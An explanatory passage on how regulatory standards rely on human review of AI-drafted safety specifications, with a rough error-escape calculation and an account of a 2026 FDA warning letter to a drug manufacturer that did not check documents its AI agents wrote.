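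### How much the rules depend on human review

Both standards let human review replace evidence about the tool that wrote the draft, so they rely on that review being effective. They also require hazard analysis, testing and several separate reviews, which allow for mistakes in that review.

A rough calculation shows how much those layers could help. Suppose two independent reviewers each find 38% of specification errors and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 38%, and if validation then catches 30% of those, 27% of specification errors escape. If the testers also know the product well enough to catch 76% of the remaining errors (a rough estimate from NASA's spacecraft), 6.5% escape.

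AI drafting could weaken these layers without breaking any rule. An engineer who writes requirements by hand has to learn how the system works, and reviewers can ask that engineer why a limit is there. An engineer who only approves a draft may know much less, and may later write the tests or advise the people who do. On the other hand, the hours saved on drafting could go into hazard analysis and tests of unusual conditions, though the standards don't require this.

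### A regulator's warning about AI-drafted specifications

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied the same principle to documents that an AI system wrote. In April 2026, it sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small drug manufacturer in Michigan that had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the agency's first citation of a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations.

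The agency objected to the company's failure to check the AI-drafted documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules, not to the use of AI to draft them. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, any output "must be reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit. The letter gives no method for carrying out the review or judging whether it was good enough. It also concerns drug production, so it sets no rules for the software in an infusion pump. Inspectors found insects and filth in the factory, so the case is not typical of companies that use AI.

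The company had distributed its drugs without process validation, the legally required step of showing beforehand that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner told inspectors that the company had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. Reading the agent's documents more carefully might not have revealed this omission, but a reviewer could have found it by comparing them with the published regulations. If the company resumes production, FDA advises it to have a qualified consultant audit its entire operation before it tries to resolve its compliance status with the agency.
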